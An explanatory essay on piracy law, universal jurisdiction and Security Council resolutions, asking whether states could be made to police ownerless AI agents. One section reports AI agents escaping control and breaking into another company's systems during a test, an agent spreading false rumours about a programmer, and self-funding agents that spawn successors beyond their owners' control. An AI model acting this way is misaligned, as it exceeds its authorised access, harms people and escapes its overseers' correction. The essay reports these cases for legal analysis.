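# Making states police non-state actors: piracy law, universal jurisdiction, Resolution 1540 and ownerless AI agents

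## How international law reaches people who have signed nothing

International law is mostly a body of rules between states. States make it by signing treaties and by following customs that they regard as legally binding, and they answer to one another when they break it. Pirates, arms traffickers and hackers have no part in making these rules and cannot join treaties. Lawyers call them non-state actors, meaning people or organisations that do not act under the lawful authority of any state. The authority matters more than the conduct. As Kontorovich recalls in *The Piracy Analogy*, a sailor who robbed merchant ships was a pirate unless he had a government licence, which made him a privateer, sometimes a respectable one.

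A treaty binds the states that agree to it. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980), the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state outside a treaty, called a third state, gets no duties or rights from it without consenting. Article 35 adds that a third state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind third states if it becomes customary international law. These articles concern only states. A smuggler is not a state, and a piece of software lacks even the legal personality it would need to hold an obligation.

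International law generally reaches private people through governments. A government that has joined a treaty against hijacking makes hijacking a crime under its own law, and the hijacker breaks that law. International law makes individuals directly liable for a few crimes, such as genocide, but someone, usually a state's police, still has to arrest them. States have developed three devices to make this work across borders: a permission for any state to act against certain offenders, a duty among treaty parties to act against suspects they hold, and an order from the UN Security Council that binds every state. Each departs from the ordinary rules on what a state may do about crime abroad.

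### Who may legislate, arrest and try

Those ordinary rules are the law of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to arrest, search or seize. In criminal cases the power to try someone normally follows the power to prescribe, because criminal courts apply their own state's law.

The two powers differ greatly in how far they extend abroad, and the classic authority on both is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when the steamer reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which heard disputes between states at the time, found that Turkey had broken no rule. It held that states had wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but that none could exercise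 its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. The limit on exercising power abroad still stands. According to Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law*, the wide discretion to apply laws abroad is looser than state practice, because a state that wants to prosecute conduct abroad points to a recognised basis for doing so.

Four of these bases depend on a nexus, meaning a link between the crime and the prosecuting state:

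- **Territory.** A state may punish crimes that happen within its borders, including crimes that only begin or end there. How thin the link may be is unsettled. One US court accepted jurisdiction because emails had passed through a server in the United States, which Ryngaert regards as problematic, since nobody who sends an email can foresee where it will travel.
- **Nationality of the offender.** Few people contest this one, though many states confine it to serious crimes or require that the act also be a crime where it took place.
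- **Nationality of the victim.** This is the most disputed basis. Common-law countries long opposed it and now accept it mainly for terrorism. The Netherlands relied on it to prosecute suspects in the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine, which killed 196 Dutch nationals, and made an agreement with Ukraine to cover the other victims.
- **Protection of vital interests.** A state may punish foreigners abroad for acts such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. International law leaves each state to decide what threatens its security, so the outer limit is vague.

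These bases overlap and have no formal ranking. According to Kontorovich, the nexus requirement exists because a crime abroad usually happens on another state's territory, and that state may see a foreign prosecution as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

There is no comparable list for enforcement. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council condemned it. States still occasionally abduct suspects abroad, and their courts sometimes try them anyway, as the US Supreme Court allowed in 1992 after a US-arranged abduction from Mexico. The current debate is about data. Some states order internet companies to produce files from servers abroad, and Ryngaert considers the legality of that unclear, while police hacking into foreign computers probably does breach the rule.

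Suppose, then, that a Chilean robs a Dutch tourist on a beach in Kenya and flies to Japan.

| State | Nexus | May its law cover the robbery? | May its police arrest him? | May its courts try him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Territory | Yes | Only in Kenya, which he has left | Yes, if Japan hands him over |
| Chile | Offender's nationality | Yes | Only in Chile | Yes, if he returns or Japan hands him over |
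| Netherlands | Victim's nationality | Arguably, if the crime is serious enough | Only in the Netherlands | Arguably, if Japan hands him over |
| Japan | None | Ordinarily no | Yes, in order to extradite him | Ordinarily no |

The states with the best claim to try him cannot arrest him in Japan, and Japan has no claim of its own. A few civil-law countries, including Austria, partly fill this gap by trying foreigners on their soil for crimes committed elsewhere when extradition proves impossible and the act is a crime in both places. Otherwise, whether he is tried depends on Japan's willingness to extradite him. If no treaty requires it to do so, Japan can leave him alone without breaking any general rule of international law.

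### Permission, treaty duty and Security Council order

The same robbery would be piracy if it took place on the high seas, with the robber attacking one private ship from another. Japan would then need no connection to it. Under Article 105 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, "every State may seize a pirate ship", arrest those on board and have its own courts decide the penalties. This is universal jurisdiction, the power to try a crime with which a state has no connection. For piracy, it comes with a power of arrest because the high seas belong to nobody. Universal jurisdiction over crimes on land includes no power to make arrests abroad. A Japanese court might be entitled to try a foreign war criminal, but Japanese police could not enter another country to arrest one.

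Article 105 uses the word "may", so it gives states a permission rather than a duty. A state that does not use the permission commits no breach, and other states cannot call it to account as they could if it had ignored a duty. Kontorovich states that the law of piracy gives every nation a right to prosecute but no duty to do so. Some states, including the United States, at times did not let their courts hear piracy cases that rested on universal jurisdiction alone. They had a practical reason to hold back, because a state that tries pirates with whom it has no connection either does unpaid police work for the states whose ships were robbed or irritates those states. Ryngaert takes the same view of customary law on the gravest international crimes, which may authorise universal jurisdiction but does not require any state to use it.

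Treaties can impose the duty. If the man in Japan had committed torture, and Japan was a party to the UN Convention against Torture, the convention's prosecute-or-extradite clause would require Japan to submit his case to its own prosecutors or hand him to another state. In *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice concluded that the clause obliges a state to prosecute, and that the state can meet this obligation by extraditing the suspect instead. Treaties on aircraft hijacking and terrorist financing have similar clauses. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, however, these clauses operate only between parties, and Ryngaert finds no sign of the general practice that would turn them into custom, so a suspect has the best chance of avoiding prosecution in a state that never joined the treaty.

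A UN member cannot avoid a binding Security Council decision by withholding its consent to that decision. Chapter VII of the UN Charter applies once the Council determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council may then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, under Article 41, and on military action under Article 42. Its decisions are binding under Article 25 because every member agreed on joining to carry them out, before knowing what they would be. Political agreement is still needed, since a decision requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and the concurrence of all five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

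For decades the Council used this power on particular conflicts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which Musmeci (2023) describes as mostly general measures that the Council imposed unilaterally on all states, chiefly to cut off terrorist financing. In 2004, Resolution 1540 ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. Japan's position changes again under such an order, because it must have laws and controls in place before any offender appears. Whether the Council should issue orders of this kind remains disputed. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, accepts that the resolutions are binding but denies that the Council has become a legislature, and observes that it has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade, which any proposal for a similar resolution on AI would have to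 take into account.

### Criminals, escaped agents and agents nobody answers for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step direction. Some agents run on a company's servers, and the company can cut them off. Others run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and the developer cannot recall the copies. People tend to use "rogue AI" for three situations that the law of jurisdiction treats very differently.

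One is a criminal who uses AI. *Who Owns This Agent?*, a 2026 study of how to trace agents to their owners, sorts harm by the operator's intent and puts malicious operators, who deploy an agent to do damage, in a separate category. Such a person is a familiar kind of non-state actor, with a nationality and a location. AI may help them act faster or make them harder to find, but the table above applies to them unchanged.

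Another case is an agent that escapes a known operator who means no harm, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during a test. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make and that the harder questions begin when delegation becomes loss of control. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds that the law gives no clear answer on who pays. Even so, there is a company to question, in a state that can regulate it. This matters because operators can prevent much of this harm. In 20 of the 22 incidents covered by Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, the agent's surroundings allowed an effect outside its approved task.

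An escape alone is also not a loss of control in the strict sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An escaped agent that its developer shuts down the next morning falls well short of that definition. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

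The remaining case is the ownerless AI agent, an AI system that acts over time with no identifiable person or organisation controlling it or answering for it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes agents designed to have no accountable principal from agents that have outlived or become detached from one. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares the problem to being bitten by a wolf, which, unlike a Pomeranian, has no owner to sue. He expects "wolves" to come from chains of agents directing other agents that are so long that no one can connect a harm to a person, and "strays" to come from agents that someone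 set running and forgot.

An AI agent can appear ownerless even when it has an owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its subject as a persistent system that acquires and spends the resources it needs without ongoing human participation. This definition leaves open who is responsible for the agent. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to cover their running costs and create successors. They run inside sealed hardware that can prevent even the person who deployed an agent from extracting its keys. But people generally deploy agents on such systems to earn money, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). The person who set an agent's objective and collects the surplus is its owner in the ordinary sense, at least while that person is alive.

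An owner nobody has found is also different from no owner at all. Weinstock gives the example of an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code, and classes it as having no owner. The programmer could not have told it from an agent with an anonymous owner, but the difference matters to the police, because tracing an owner makes the case an ordinary one. Even when there is no owner, there may still be a defendant. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that breaks away from the company that made it, and suggests that the law could hold the maker strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. The hard cases that remain are those in which the maker has died or dissolved, or in which, as Leibo and colleagues put it, the agent grew out of open-source code from contributors all over the world.

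An ownerless AI agent has no nationality. It may run on servers in one country, do damage in another and copy itself to a third. Each of those states may have jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, but none has any particular duty to the others to look for the agent. An agent that its known operator can no longer control can end up in much the same position. Piracy law offers limited support for making every state responsible for stopping these agents. Although suppressing piracy is said to be every state's responsibility, the law permits every state to act and, on Kontorovich's account, obliges none to prosecute. A duty to stop AI agents would have to come from a treaty, the Security Council or a custom that does not yet exist.

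## What the law of piracy permits and requires

Piracy was the first offence recognised as a crime against international law with universal jurisdiction, meaning that any state may punish it (Shearer, 2017). The modern rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), which most states have joined. The United States has not, but the Institute of International Law (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, considers that the convention's piracy articles reflect customary law, which also binds the United States.

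### The "enemy of all mankind"

For centuries lawyers have called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, the enemy of all mankind. Kontorovich argues that the phrase meant, in practice, that a warship could attack pirates without a declaration of war. *Hostis* is the Latin word for an enemy in war, and writers first used the phrase for organised sea raiders who fought all their neighbours, then later for ordinary robbers at sea. Supporters of universal jurisdiction over human rights crimes have read the phrase more broadly, as a reason for letting every state punish the pirate.

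Navies could also try captured pirates on board and hang them. According to *Piracy and International Law*, published by the Jerusalem think tank JCFA during the surge in Somali piracy, the old law treated pirates as both criminals and military enemies, and a captor could choose whichever was more convenient. Modern law treats them only as criminals, so except in immediate self-defence, a navy must try to arrest them and cannot simply make war on them.

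Judges knew that pirates were not literally "enemies of all mankind". In *The Ambrose Light* (1885), a New York court had to decide the fate of a ship belonging to Colombian rebels who were blockading the port of Cartagena. The claimants argued that the rebels were not enemies of all mankind because they fought only their own government. The judge rejected this argument because most pirates also chose their targets, and said the phrase applied to pirates only in the general sense in which it applied to other serious criminals. The court still released the ship, because the US government had implicitly recognised the rebels as a party to a civil war.

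The English judge Matthew Hale also applied the phrase to murder, over which there was no universal jurisdiction, so it did not mark piracy as the worst of crimes. On Kontorovich's reading, pirates were distinctive because they acted without the backing of any state. Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1844 that a pirate is everyone's enemy because he attacks the ships of any or all nations without public authority. In the *Lotus* case, Judge John Bassett Moore, whom Shearer quotes, put more weight on the location, since no nation has the right or the duty to police the high seas. On either account, a state that seizes a pirate at sea is unlikely to offend another government. Kontorovich does not claim that this fully explains the rule.

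### The convention's articles on piracy

| Article | Content | Permission or duty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All states cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" in repressing piracy outside any state's jurisdiction | Duty |
| 101 | Defines piracy | Definition |
| 103 | A pirate ship is one that the people in dominant control intend to use for piracy, or have used for it and still control | Definition |
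| 105 | Any state may seize a pirate ship and arrest those on board, and its courts may decide the penalties | Permission |
| 106 | A state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds owes the ship's flag state compensation | Duty |
| 107 | Only warships, military aircraft and clearly marked, authorised government craft may make the seizure | Limit on the permission |
| 110 | A warship may board a foreign ship if it reasonably suspects piracy, or suspects that the ship has no nationality | Permission |

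Article 101 defines piracy as an illegal act of violence, detention or depredation (plunder), committed for private ends by the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft against another ship or aircraft, or the people or property on board, on the high seas. It also covers attacks in any other place outside the jurisdiction of every state. As JCFA points out, this definition is wider than the older law, which centred on robbery, so a murder during an attack on another ship is now piracy even if the killers take nothing. Article 101 also covers anyone who knowingly takes part in operating a pirate ship, or who incites or intentionally facilitates an attack.

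Drones pose a difficulty for piracy law because they have neither crew nor passengers. The International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that codifies international law, is drafting articles on piracy. The chair of its drafting committee, Fife (2026), reported in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea* that the committee had provisionally agreed that an autonomous or remotely operated ship or aircraft can be used to commit piracy as well as be its victim. The committee understood "autonomous" to include vehicles controlled by artificial intelligence. It decided against adding "maritime cybercrime" because the term is hard to define and covers many acts unrelated to piracy. The draft definition of piracy still refers to a crew or passengers, and does not specify who the pirate would be if nobody directed the vessel.

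A pirate ship can keep its nationality. Article 104 leaves that to the law of the state that granted it, so a ship may be lawfully registered in Panama and still be open to seizure by any state. If a warship suspects that a vessel is stateless, Article 110 allows it to send a boat with an officer to check the ship's papers and, if suspicion remains, to search further. Article 105 lets the seizing state keep a pirate ship and try its crew, but Article 110 does not itself authorise either for a stateless vessel. This limit matters to any comparison between stateless ships and software without an owner. Stateless vessels also have weaker protection against mistaken seizure, because compensation under Article 106 goes to the flag state and a stateless vessel has no flag state to claim it.

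The convention leaves states free not to prosecute pirates, and it does not require them to make piracy a crime. The drafters did include such a duty for undersea cables in Article 113, which requires every state to make it a punishable offence for its ships, or people subject to its jurisdiction, to break a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, reminded his fellow members of the Commission that the convention permits states to criminalise piracy but does not oblige them to.

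Article 100 requires states to cooperate against piracy "to the fullest possible extent", but it lists no acts that a state must perform, such as patrolling, sharing evidence or accepting suspects for trial, so it is hard to show that a state has broken this duty. An international tribunal first considered the duty in the *Enrica Lexie* case, which arose after two Italian marines on board a tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen in 2012. Italy argued, among other things, that India had violated Article 100. *PCA Releases Award in Enrica Lexie Incident Case* (Schoenberger, 2020) reports that the tribunal found no violation.

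States have supplied some of the missing detail through regional arrangements. The International Law Commission has reviewed those in the Caribbean, Asia, and West and Central Africa, among others. A speaker told the Commission that the amended Djibouti Code of Conduct, which covers the western Indian Ocean, calls on participating states to cooperate in arresting, investigating and prosecuting offenders. That is much more specific than Article 100, but the code applies only to the states that have signed up to it.

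A state that is willing to prosecute pirates still needs its own statute. The convention defines piracy but sets no penalty, and in most legal systems a court cannot convict someone of an offence that national law does not contain. If the statute covers only attacks on the state's own ships, its courts cannot use the wider jurisdiction that international law allows. Nor can a state extend universal jurisdiction by defining piracy more broadly in its own law, because, as Kontorovich notes, that jurisdiction covers only acts within the international definition. In 2023 the Institute of International Law expressed concern that national piracy laws were still not uniform and were sometimes inadequate.

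The Commission's draft articles would partly correct this. They would require each state to make piracy an offence under its criminal law and establish its jurisdiction over it. But Fife made clear that the committee did not mean to oblige states to exercise that jurisdiction, so a state could meet every requirement in the draft as it stood in July 2026 without ever trying a pirate.

### One capture, from sighting to trial

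Suppose the crew of a European frigate patrolling 100 nautical miles off Somalia sees six armed men in a skiff, with a ladder, heading towards a tanker. They are inside Somalia's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The frigate can still act, because Article 58(2) extends the piracy rules to this zone as far as they are compatible with the coastal state's rights there, as the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* explains.

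The captain must first decide when to act. Once the men have boarded another ship, they have hostages, and the pressure to negotiate is overwhelming. Carrying rifles in a fishing boat is not an international crime. But under Article 103 of the convention, the skiff is already a pirate ship if the men in control of it intend to attack, so the frigate does not have to wait for them to try to board. JCFA overstates the limits when it argues that a navy can do little before that point. Someone will have to prove the intention later, however, which is difficult because most Somali pirates really were fishermen part of the time. In one case, a US Navy crew came across a disabled motorboat full of armed suspects and gave the suspects a ride.

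The men may also run for the coast. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore they are in the territorial sea, where Somalia is sovereign and the frigate needs its consent to follow. Oyarzábal has drawn attention to the delay between a request for consent and the answer, and a fast skiff can reach a beach in that time.

If the frigate catches them at sea, it can board under Article 110 and seize the skiff under Article 105. Mistakes at this stage can be expensive or fatal. In November 2008 India reported that one of its frigates had sunk a pirate mother ship, the larger vessel from which pirates launch their skiffs. The ship was a Thai trawler that pirates had captured, and only one of its 16 crew survived. Article 105 would have allowed India to seize the trawler, since it covers ships that pirates have taken and still control.

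The six men are now prisoners on a warship. The piracy articles allow their arrest but do not limit how long the navy may hold them or set a deadline for bringing them before a judge. Human rights law also applies, and it can discourage arrests. Britain reportedly told its ships not to capture pirates because the Foreign Office feared that they could claim asylum once on board. Sending them back to Somalia might have exposed them to torture or an unfair trial.

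A navy that does not want to take its prisoners home has to find another country willing to try them. Britain made such an arrangement with Kenya in December 2008. Article 105 complicates these transfers because it mentions only the courts of the state that made the seizure, but Kenya can answer that customary law allows any state to try a pirate. The Commission's drafting committee evidently wanted to settle the point, since its text would let courts in other states decide the penalties under transfer agreements. A transfer still needs the receiving state's consent, which no rule of piracy law requires it to give.

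At trial, the men are likely to say they are fishermen whom a foreign navy seized by mistake. Such mistakes happen, so the court has to take the claim seriously. The prosecution must call naval officers away from active duty to testify, along with sailors who have since gone home to several countries. The defence may need witnesses from Somalia, who are even harder to reach. Interpreters are scarce. In the two cases that Western powers had brought to Kenya by the time JCFA's analysis appeared, the defendants also alleged that their captors had tortured them.

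JCFA accepts that these difficulties are real but considers complaints about gaps in international law mostly an excuse. Denmark suggested that it could not punish Somali pirates, although it had been among the first European countries to prosecute Serb officers for crimes in Bosnia. The comparison is fair on international law, but it does not show whether Danish law had a suitable offence for this kind of attack. Without one, a prosecutor could not use the power that international law gives.

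### What the definition leaves out

An attack that would be piracy farther out to sea is "armed robbery at sea" if it takes place within a state's territorial sea, and it is primarily for the coastal state to deal with. The International Law Commission defined the two offences separately because the scope for other states to act depends so heavily on where the crime takes place. The convention reduced the area in which foreign navies may act against pirates by letting states claim a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, where the traditional limit had been three.

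The effect is greatest in straits, where ships must pass close to shore. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, received reports of 171 actual or attempted attacks in 2025, up from 146 the year before. According to Infomarine's *IMO Annual Piracy Report*, most of the rise came from the Straits of Malacca and Singapore. The total combines piracy with armed robbery, so it is not a count of the attacks a foreign navy could lawfully have stopped.

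Another gap is that the definition leaves out most attacks from within a ship. Article 101 requires violence against *another* ship, so passengers who take over the ship they are travelling on are generally not pirates, even on the high seas. Mutiny by a private crew falls outside the definition for the same reason. Article 102 treats a warship or government ship whose crew has mutinied as a private ship, so those mutineers become pirates only if they attack another ship.

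The hardest words to interpret are "private ends", which the convention does not define. Shearer describes piracy as violence for private gain, and on that view a group that attacks ships for a political cause is not committing piracy. In Kontorovich's account of the older law, the test was whether the attackers had a state's permission, so a rebel or militant without it would be acting for private ends whatever his motives. The second reading fits the history better, including *The Ambrose Light*, where recognition as a party to a war helped the rebels but their political aims did not. But the uncertainty gives a cautious government a reason to leave politically motivated attackers alone.

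Lawyers have long known about these problems. The Institute of International Law acknowledged in its 2009 Naples Declaration that the law of piracy does not cover every act of violence that endangers shipping. Teillet (2023) criticised the Commission's first report on piracy for leaving the questions of violence and private ends unresolved. The Commission's draft definition still repeats the wording of Article 101 almost exactly.

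### The 1988 convention on attacks against shipping

In 1985 Palestinian gunmen hijacked the Italian cruise liner *Achille Lauro*. They had boarded as passengers and had political demands, so the attack lacked both the second ship and the private motive that the definition of piracy requires. States responded in 1988 by adopting the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (SUA Convention). According to the IMO's *SUA Treaties*, it covers the seizure of ships by force, violence against people on board, and the placing of devices likely to destroy or damage a ship. It does not require a second ship or a private motive, and it can apply to armed robbery in territorial waters.

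Unlike piracy law, the convention also requires its parties to create the necessary criminal offences, establish jurisdiction over them, and either prosecute suspects or extradite them. This last duty is like the one in the torture convention.

The 1988 SUA Convention requires a party to prosecute or extradite a suspect only if the suspect is found in its territory, so a warship that releases its prisoners at sea may never trigger the duty. The convention also gives navies no new right to board foreign ships, which still requires a basis in piracy law, another treaty or the flag state's consent.

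Many states joined the convention but rarely used it. JCFA counted 149 participating states with almost 93% of the world's merchant tonnage, and found only one prosecution in the two decades after 1988, an American case against a deranged ship's cook who had taken over a fishing boat. That count dates from early in the Somali crisis and may omit unreported cases. It still suggests that a clear duty to prosecute does little if suspects seldom reach the territory of a state that wants to try them.

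### The Security Council and Somalia

By 2008 the territorial gap had become acute off Somalia. The country's transitional government could not patrol its waters, and pirates were hijacking ships that carried food aid. The Security Council responded on 2 June by unanimously adopting Resolution 1816 under Chapter VII. The resolution allowed states cooperating with the Somali government to enter Somalia's territorial waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against piracy and armed robbery, as long as they kept to what the law already allowed on the high seas.

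Several governments worried that this would become a general rule. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia's Coast* (2008), a press account of the meeting, records that Indonesia had strong reservations about any step that might rewrite the law of the sea. South Africa insisted that the threat to peace was the situation in Somalia, and that piracy was only a symptom. The Council addressed these concerns in the resolution, which applies only to Somalia, relies on a letter of consent from the Somali government, and does not count as evidence of customary law.

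In December, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1846* (2008) renewed the permission for 12 months and extended it to regional organisations, just as the European Union was launching its first naval operation. It also urged parties to the 1988 convention to carry out their obligations in full. Two weeks later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1851* (2008) allowed "all necessary measures that are appropriate in Somalia", which includes action on land. It also noted with concern that a lack of capacity and national legislation, and confusion over what to do with captured pirates, had led to some pirates being freed.

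As a remedy, it suggested using "shipriders", police officers from a country willing to hold the trial who travel on another country's warship. They can gather evidence from the start and take custody of suspects for their own courts. Within Somali territorial waters, this too needed the Somali government's advance consent.

The new powers did not immediately deter the pirates, whose attacks became bolder after June and moved further out to sea. JCFA speculates that pirates saw less reason to stay near the coast once it no longer protected them, but allows that a run of successful hijackings may simply have encouraged them. Critics, including an American admiral in the region, immediately objected to the power to act on land because forces using it would find it hard to tell pirates from other Somalis.

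All three resolutions rested on Chapter VII, but the Council did not use it to order any state to fight pirates. The resolutions provide that cooperating states "may" enter Somali waters, and they only call upon states to cooperate in investigation and prosecution. A government that sent no ships and tried no suspects did not breach them. If piracy overwhelmed another coastal state, foreign navies could not rely on the Somali resolutions to enter its waters. They would need either that state's consent or a new Council decision.

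## Who prosecutes pirates in practice

Any state may try a pirate, but states have very rarely tried pirates with whom they had no connection. Alfred Rubin, who wrote a history of the law of piracy, listed fewer than five such trials in 300 years. The surge of attacks off Somalia from 2008 gave governments an unusually good chance to hold more, because they had a large naval force in the area and no state backed the pirates. Several researchers have since counted how often governments did so.

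### How often states use the permission

In 2010, Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art published a count of how many piracy incidents reported on the high seas had led to a prosecution by a state with no connection to the crime. The share was under 1% for 1998 to 2007 and under 4% for the Somali crisis that followed, according to Kontorovich's *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019). *The Tragedy of Universal Jurisdiction*, an essay by Bellish, a staff member of the Oceans Beyond Piracy project, gives the total for 1998 to 2009 as 14 prosecutions for 1,063 incidents, or 1.3%.

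Piracy suits this kind of study because maritime organisations keep reliable records of attacks, while nobody has a comparable total for torture or war crimes. The share is low partly because the 1,063 incidents include attacks after which the pirates escaped. The 14 prosecutions also leave out trials by states that had a nexus. Bellish concludes that a state is over 75 times more likely to prosecute when it has a nexus, but this does not follow. He seems to have compared the 14 incidents with the other 1,049, which would work only if every one of the others had ended in a trial by a state with a nexus.

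The release of captured suspects is better evidence of unwillingness. Warships off Somalia stopped many attacks and then let the suspects go, so often that the practice became known as "catch and release". According to Kontorovich, governments routinely blamed the cost of trials and imprisonment. Navies had already paid for the patrols and captures, so the remaining costs alone were enough to deter governments.

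For his 2014 study, *Prosecuting Pirates*, Kenneth Scott surveyed 33 officials from national prosecution services and international organisations. In the passages that Kontorovich quotes, Scott reports that no country really wanted to take a piracy case unless it had a strong national link and felt significant pressure to act, usually after a particular incident. After almost every attack, the first question was still whether anyone would prosecute, and frequently no one would. Many of the officials saw only modest progress over the previous five or six years. The survey was small and recorded impressions rather than case files, but the officials dealt with these cases and were well placed to know whether any government was willing to prosecute.

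Britain showed the same reluctance when it had the most powerful navy in the world. In the early twentieth century, pirates regularly attacked British-owned ships on the Yangtze and in the South China Sea. The British government made the shipowners pay for their own naval protection and threatened to withdraw the forces if they refused. The owners sued for a refund and lost in 1932. The appeal judges repeatedly remarked that the ships mostly carried Chinese passengers and cargo between Chinese ports, so China received much of the benefit.

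In a nineteenth-century case, a British captain named Trotter pursued and caught pirates suspected of robbing an American ship. Britain sent them to the United States for trial. Defence counsel found it so odd for a British officer to go to this trouble that he speculated about Trotter's "mysterious" motives.

### The free-rider argument

Kontorovich explains this reluctance by treating a piracy trial as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. The state that holds the trial bears the whole cost, while safer seas benefit every country that trades by ship, so each government does best if another one prosecutes.

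To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a trial costs 2 million dollars and prevents 10 million dollars of harm, spread evenly over 100 states. The world gains 8 million dollars on balance, but the state that holds the trial loses 1.9 million, because its share of the benefit is only 100,000. No state therefore volunteers. The result changes if one state has a much larger stake than the others, or if someone else pays.

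| Prosecuting state (invented figures) | Harm it avoids | Cost it bears | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 states with equal stakes | $0.1 million | $2 million | Loses $1.9 million |
| A state that would suffer 30% of the harm | $3 million | $2 million | Gains $1 million |
| One of 100 states with equal stakes, with all its costs paid by others | $0.1 million | Nothing | Gains $0.1 million |

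In this example, a state that pays for the trial alone needs at least a fifth of the total stake to break even. If all 100 states paid 20,000 dollars each, each would gain 80,000 dollars overall. But a state that refused to pay would keep its full 100,000 dollars as long as the others covered the gap, so raising the money is also a free-rider problem. This one is easier to solve, because a few rich states with a lot of shipping may be willing to pay most of the bill.

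Universal jurisdiction can also leave states waiting for one another to act. Ordinarily, only a few states can prosecute a given crime, and each knows that if none of them does, nobody will. Universal jurisdiction lets every other state prosecute too, but makes none of them responsible for doing so. Bellish infers that fewer grounds for prosecution can sometimes be better, at least when the suspects are people who negotiate ransoms for pirates. That seems too strong, because a shipowner's government would hold back only if it believed another state might step in, and it has little reason to believe that, given the record.

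Kontorovich accepts that states sometimes act generously, for example by sending disaster relief. He expects them to try pirates out of generosity only when the trial costs little and suits their other interests. The naval patrols are harder to explain this way, since they also protect every country's ships and cost a great deal. One possible explanation is that a patrol protects a country's trade immediately, while the effect of one more trial is slow and uncertain. A government with many ships in the Gulf of Aden could then have good reason to send a frigate but refuse to try the men it catches.

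### Paying other countries to hold the trials

The naval powers' solution was to pay Seychelles and other countries in the region to prosecute suspects, under transfer agreements like the one between Britain and Kenya. Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of "Universal Jurisdiction" in Response to Somali Piracy*, describes these as bilateral memoranda of understanding, under which the regional state prosecutes on behalf of the capturing state in return for money and other incentives. Kontorovich calls such trials "universality for hire". An international trust fund, set up in January 2010, was meant mainly to pay for the prosecution and detention of suspects in the region. The Security Council encouraged these arrangements in several resolutions.

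This moves a country such as Seychelles from the first row of the table above to the third. It also explains how catch and release could coexist with a large number of trials. A navy with an agreement could send its prisoners to the other country if that country's government accepted them.

Garrod set out to find all the resulting prosecutions. The study covers the legislation of 85 states and the prosecution of 1,248 suspects in 23 of them over ten years from 2006. Thirteen of the 23 had sent warships to the Gulf of Aden, and the other ten were regional states that took no part in the naval patrols. By Garrod's count, Somalia carried out 43% of the regional prosecutions, or about a third of the worldwide total.

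| Where the trials took place | Share of all suspects | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen states that had sent warships | 22% | 275 |
| Somalia | 34% | 420 |
| Nine other states in the region | 44% | 555 |

Somalia tried its own nationals, which any state may do. The states with warships prosecuted when pirates had harmed their own ships, nationals or companies. Garrod finds that in the remaining cases, the regional state either had its own close connection to the case or was acting for a naval power under one of the agreements. On this evidence, hardly any state tried Somali pirates solely on behalf of the international community.

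A comparison with trials for war crimes and other atrocities supports the same conclusion. Garrod identifies five states that together account for 71% of the prosecutions for international crimes committed abroad since the Second World War. The same five prosecuted less than 7% of the Somali pirates. Another five account for 19% of the atrocity prosecutions and tried no pirates. If these governments were acting out of a general commitment to punishing international crimes, one would expect more overlap between the states that prosecute atrocities and those that prosecute pirates.

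Garrod's 1,248 suspects are consistent with Kontorovich and Art's figure of under 4%. Kontorovich and Art counted incidents, stopped in 2009 and looked only for prosecutions without a nexus. Garrod counted people, and one attack can produce a dozen suspects. He also included trials of every kind. Neither study gives the share of captured pirates who were brought to court, which would be the most direct measure of how well the system worked.

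The quality of the early trials was uneven. *Piracy Prosecutions in National Courts* (2012) examined five decisions from 2010 by courts in Kenya, Seychelles, the Netherlands and the United States. The courts had to decide what counts as piracy, whether they had jurisdiction, and whether the conduct was already a crime under a law that applied to the defendant. The article concluded that national courts did not yet have the consistency or expertise these questions required. Paying a country to hold a trial can overcome its reluctance, but it does not give its judges experience in piracy law.

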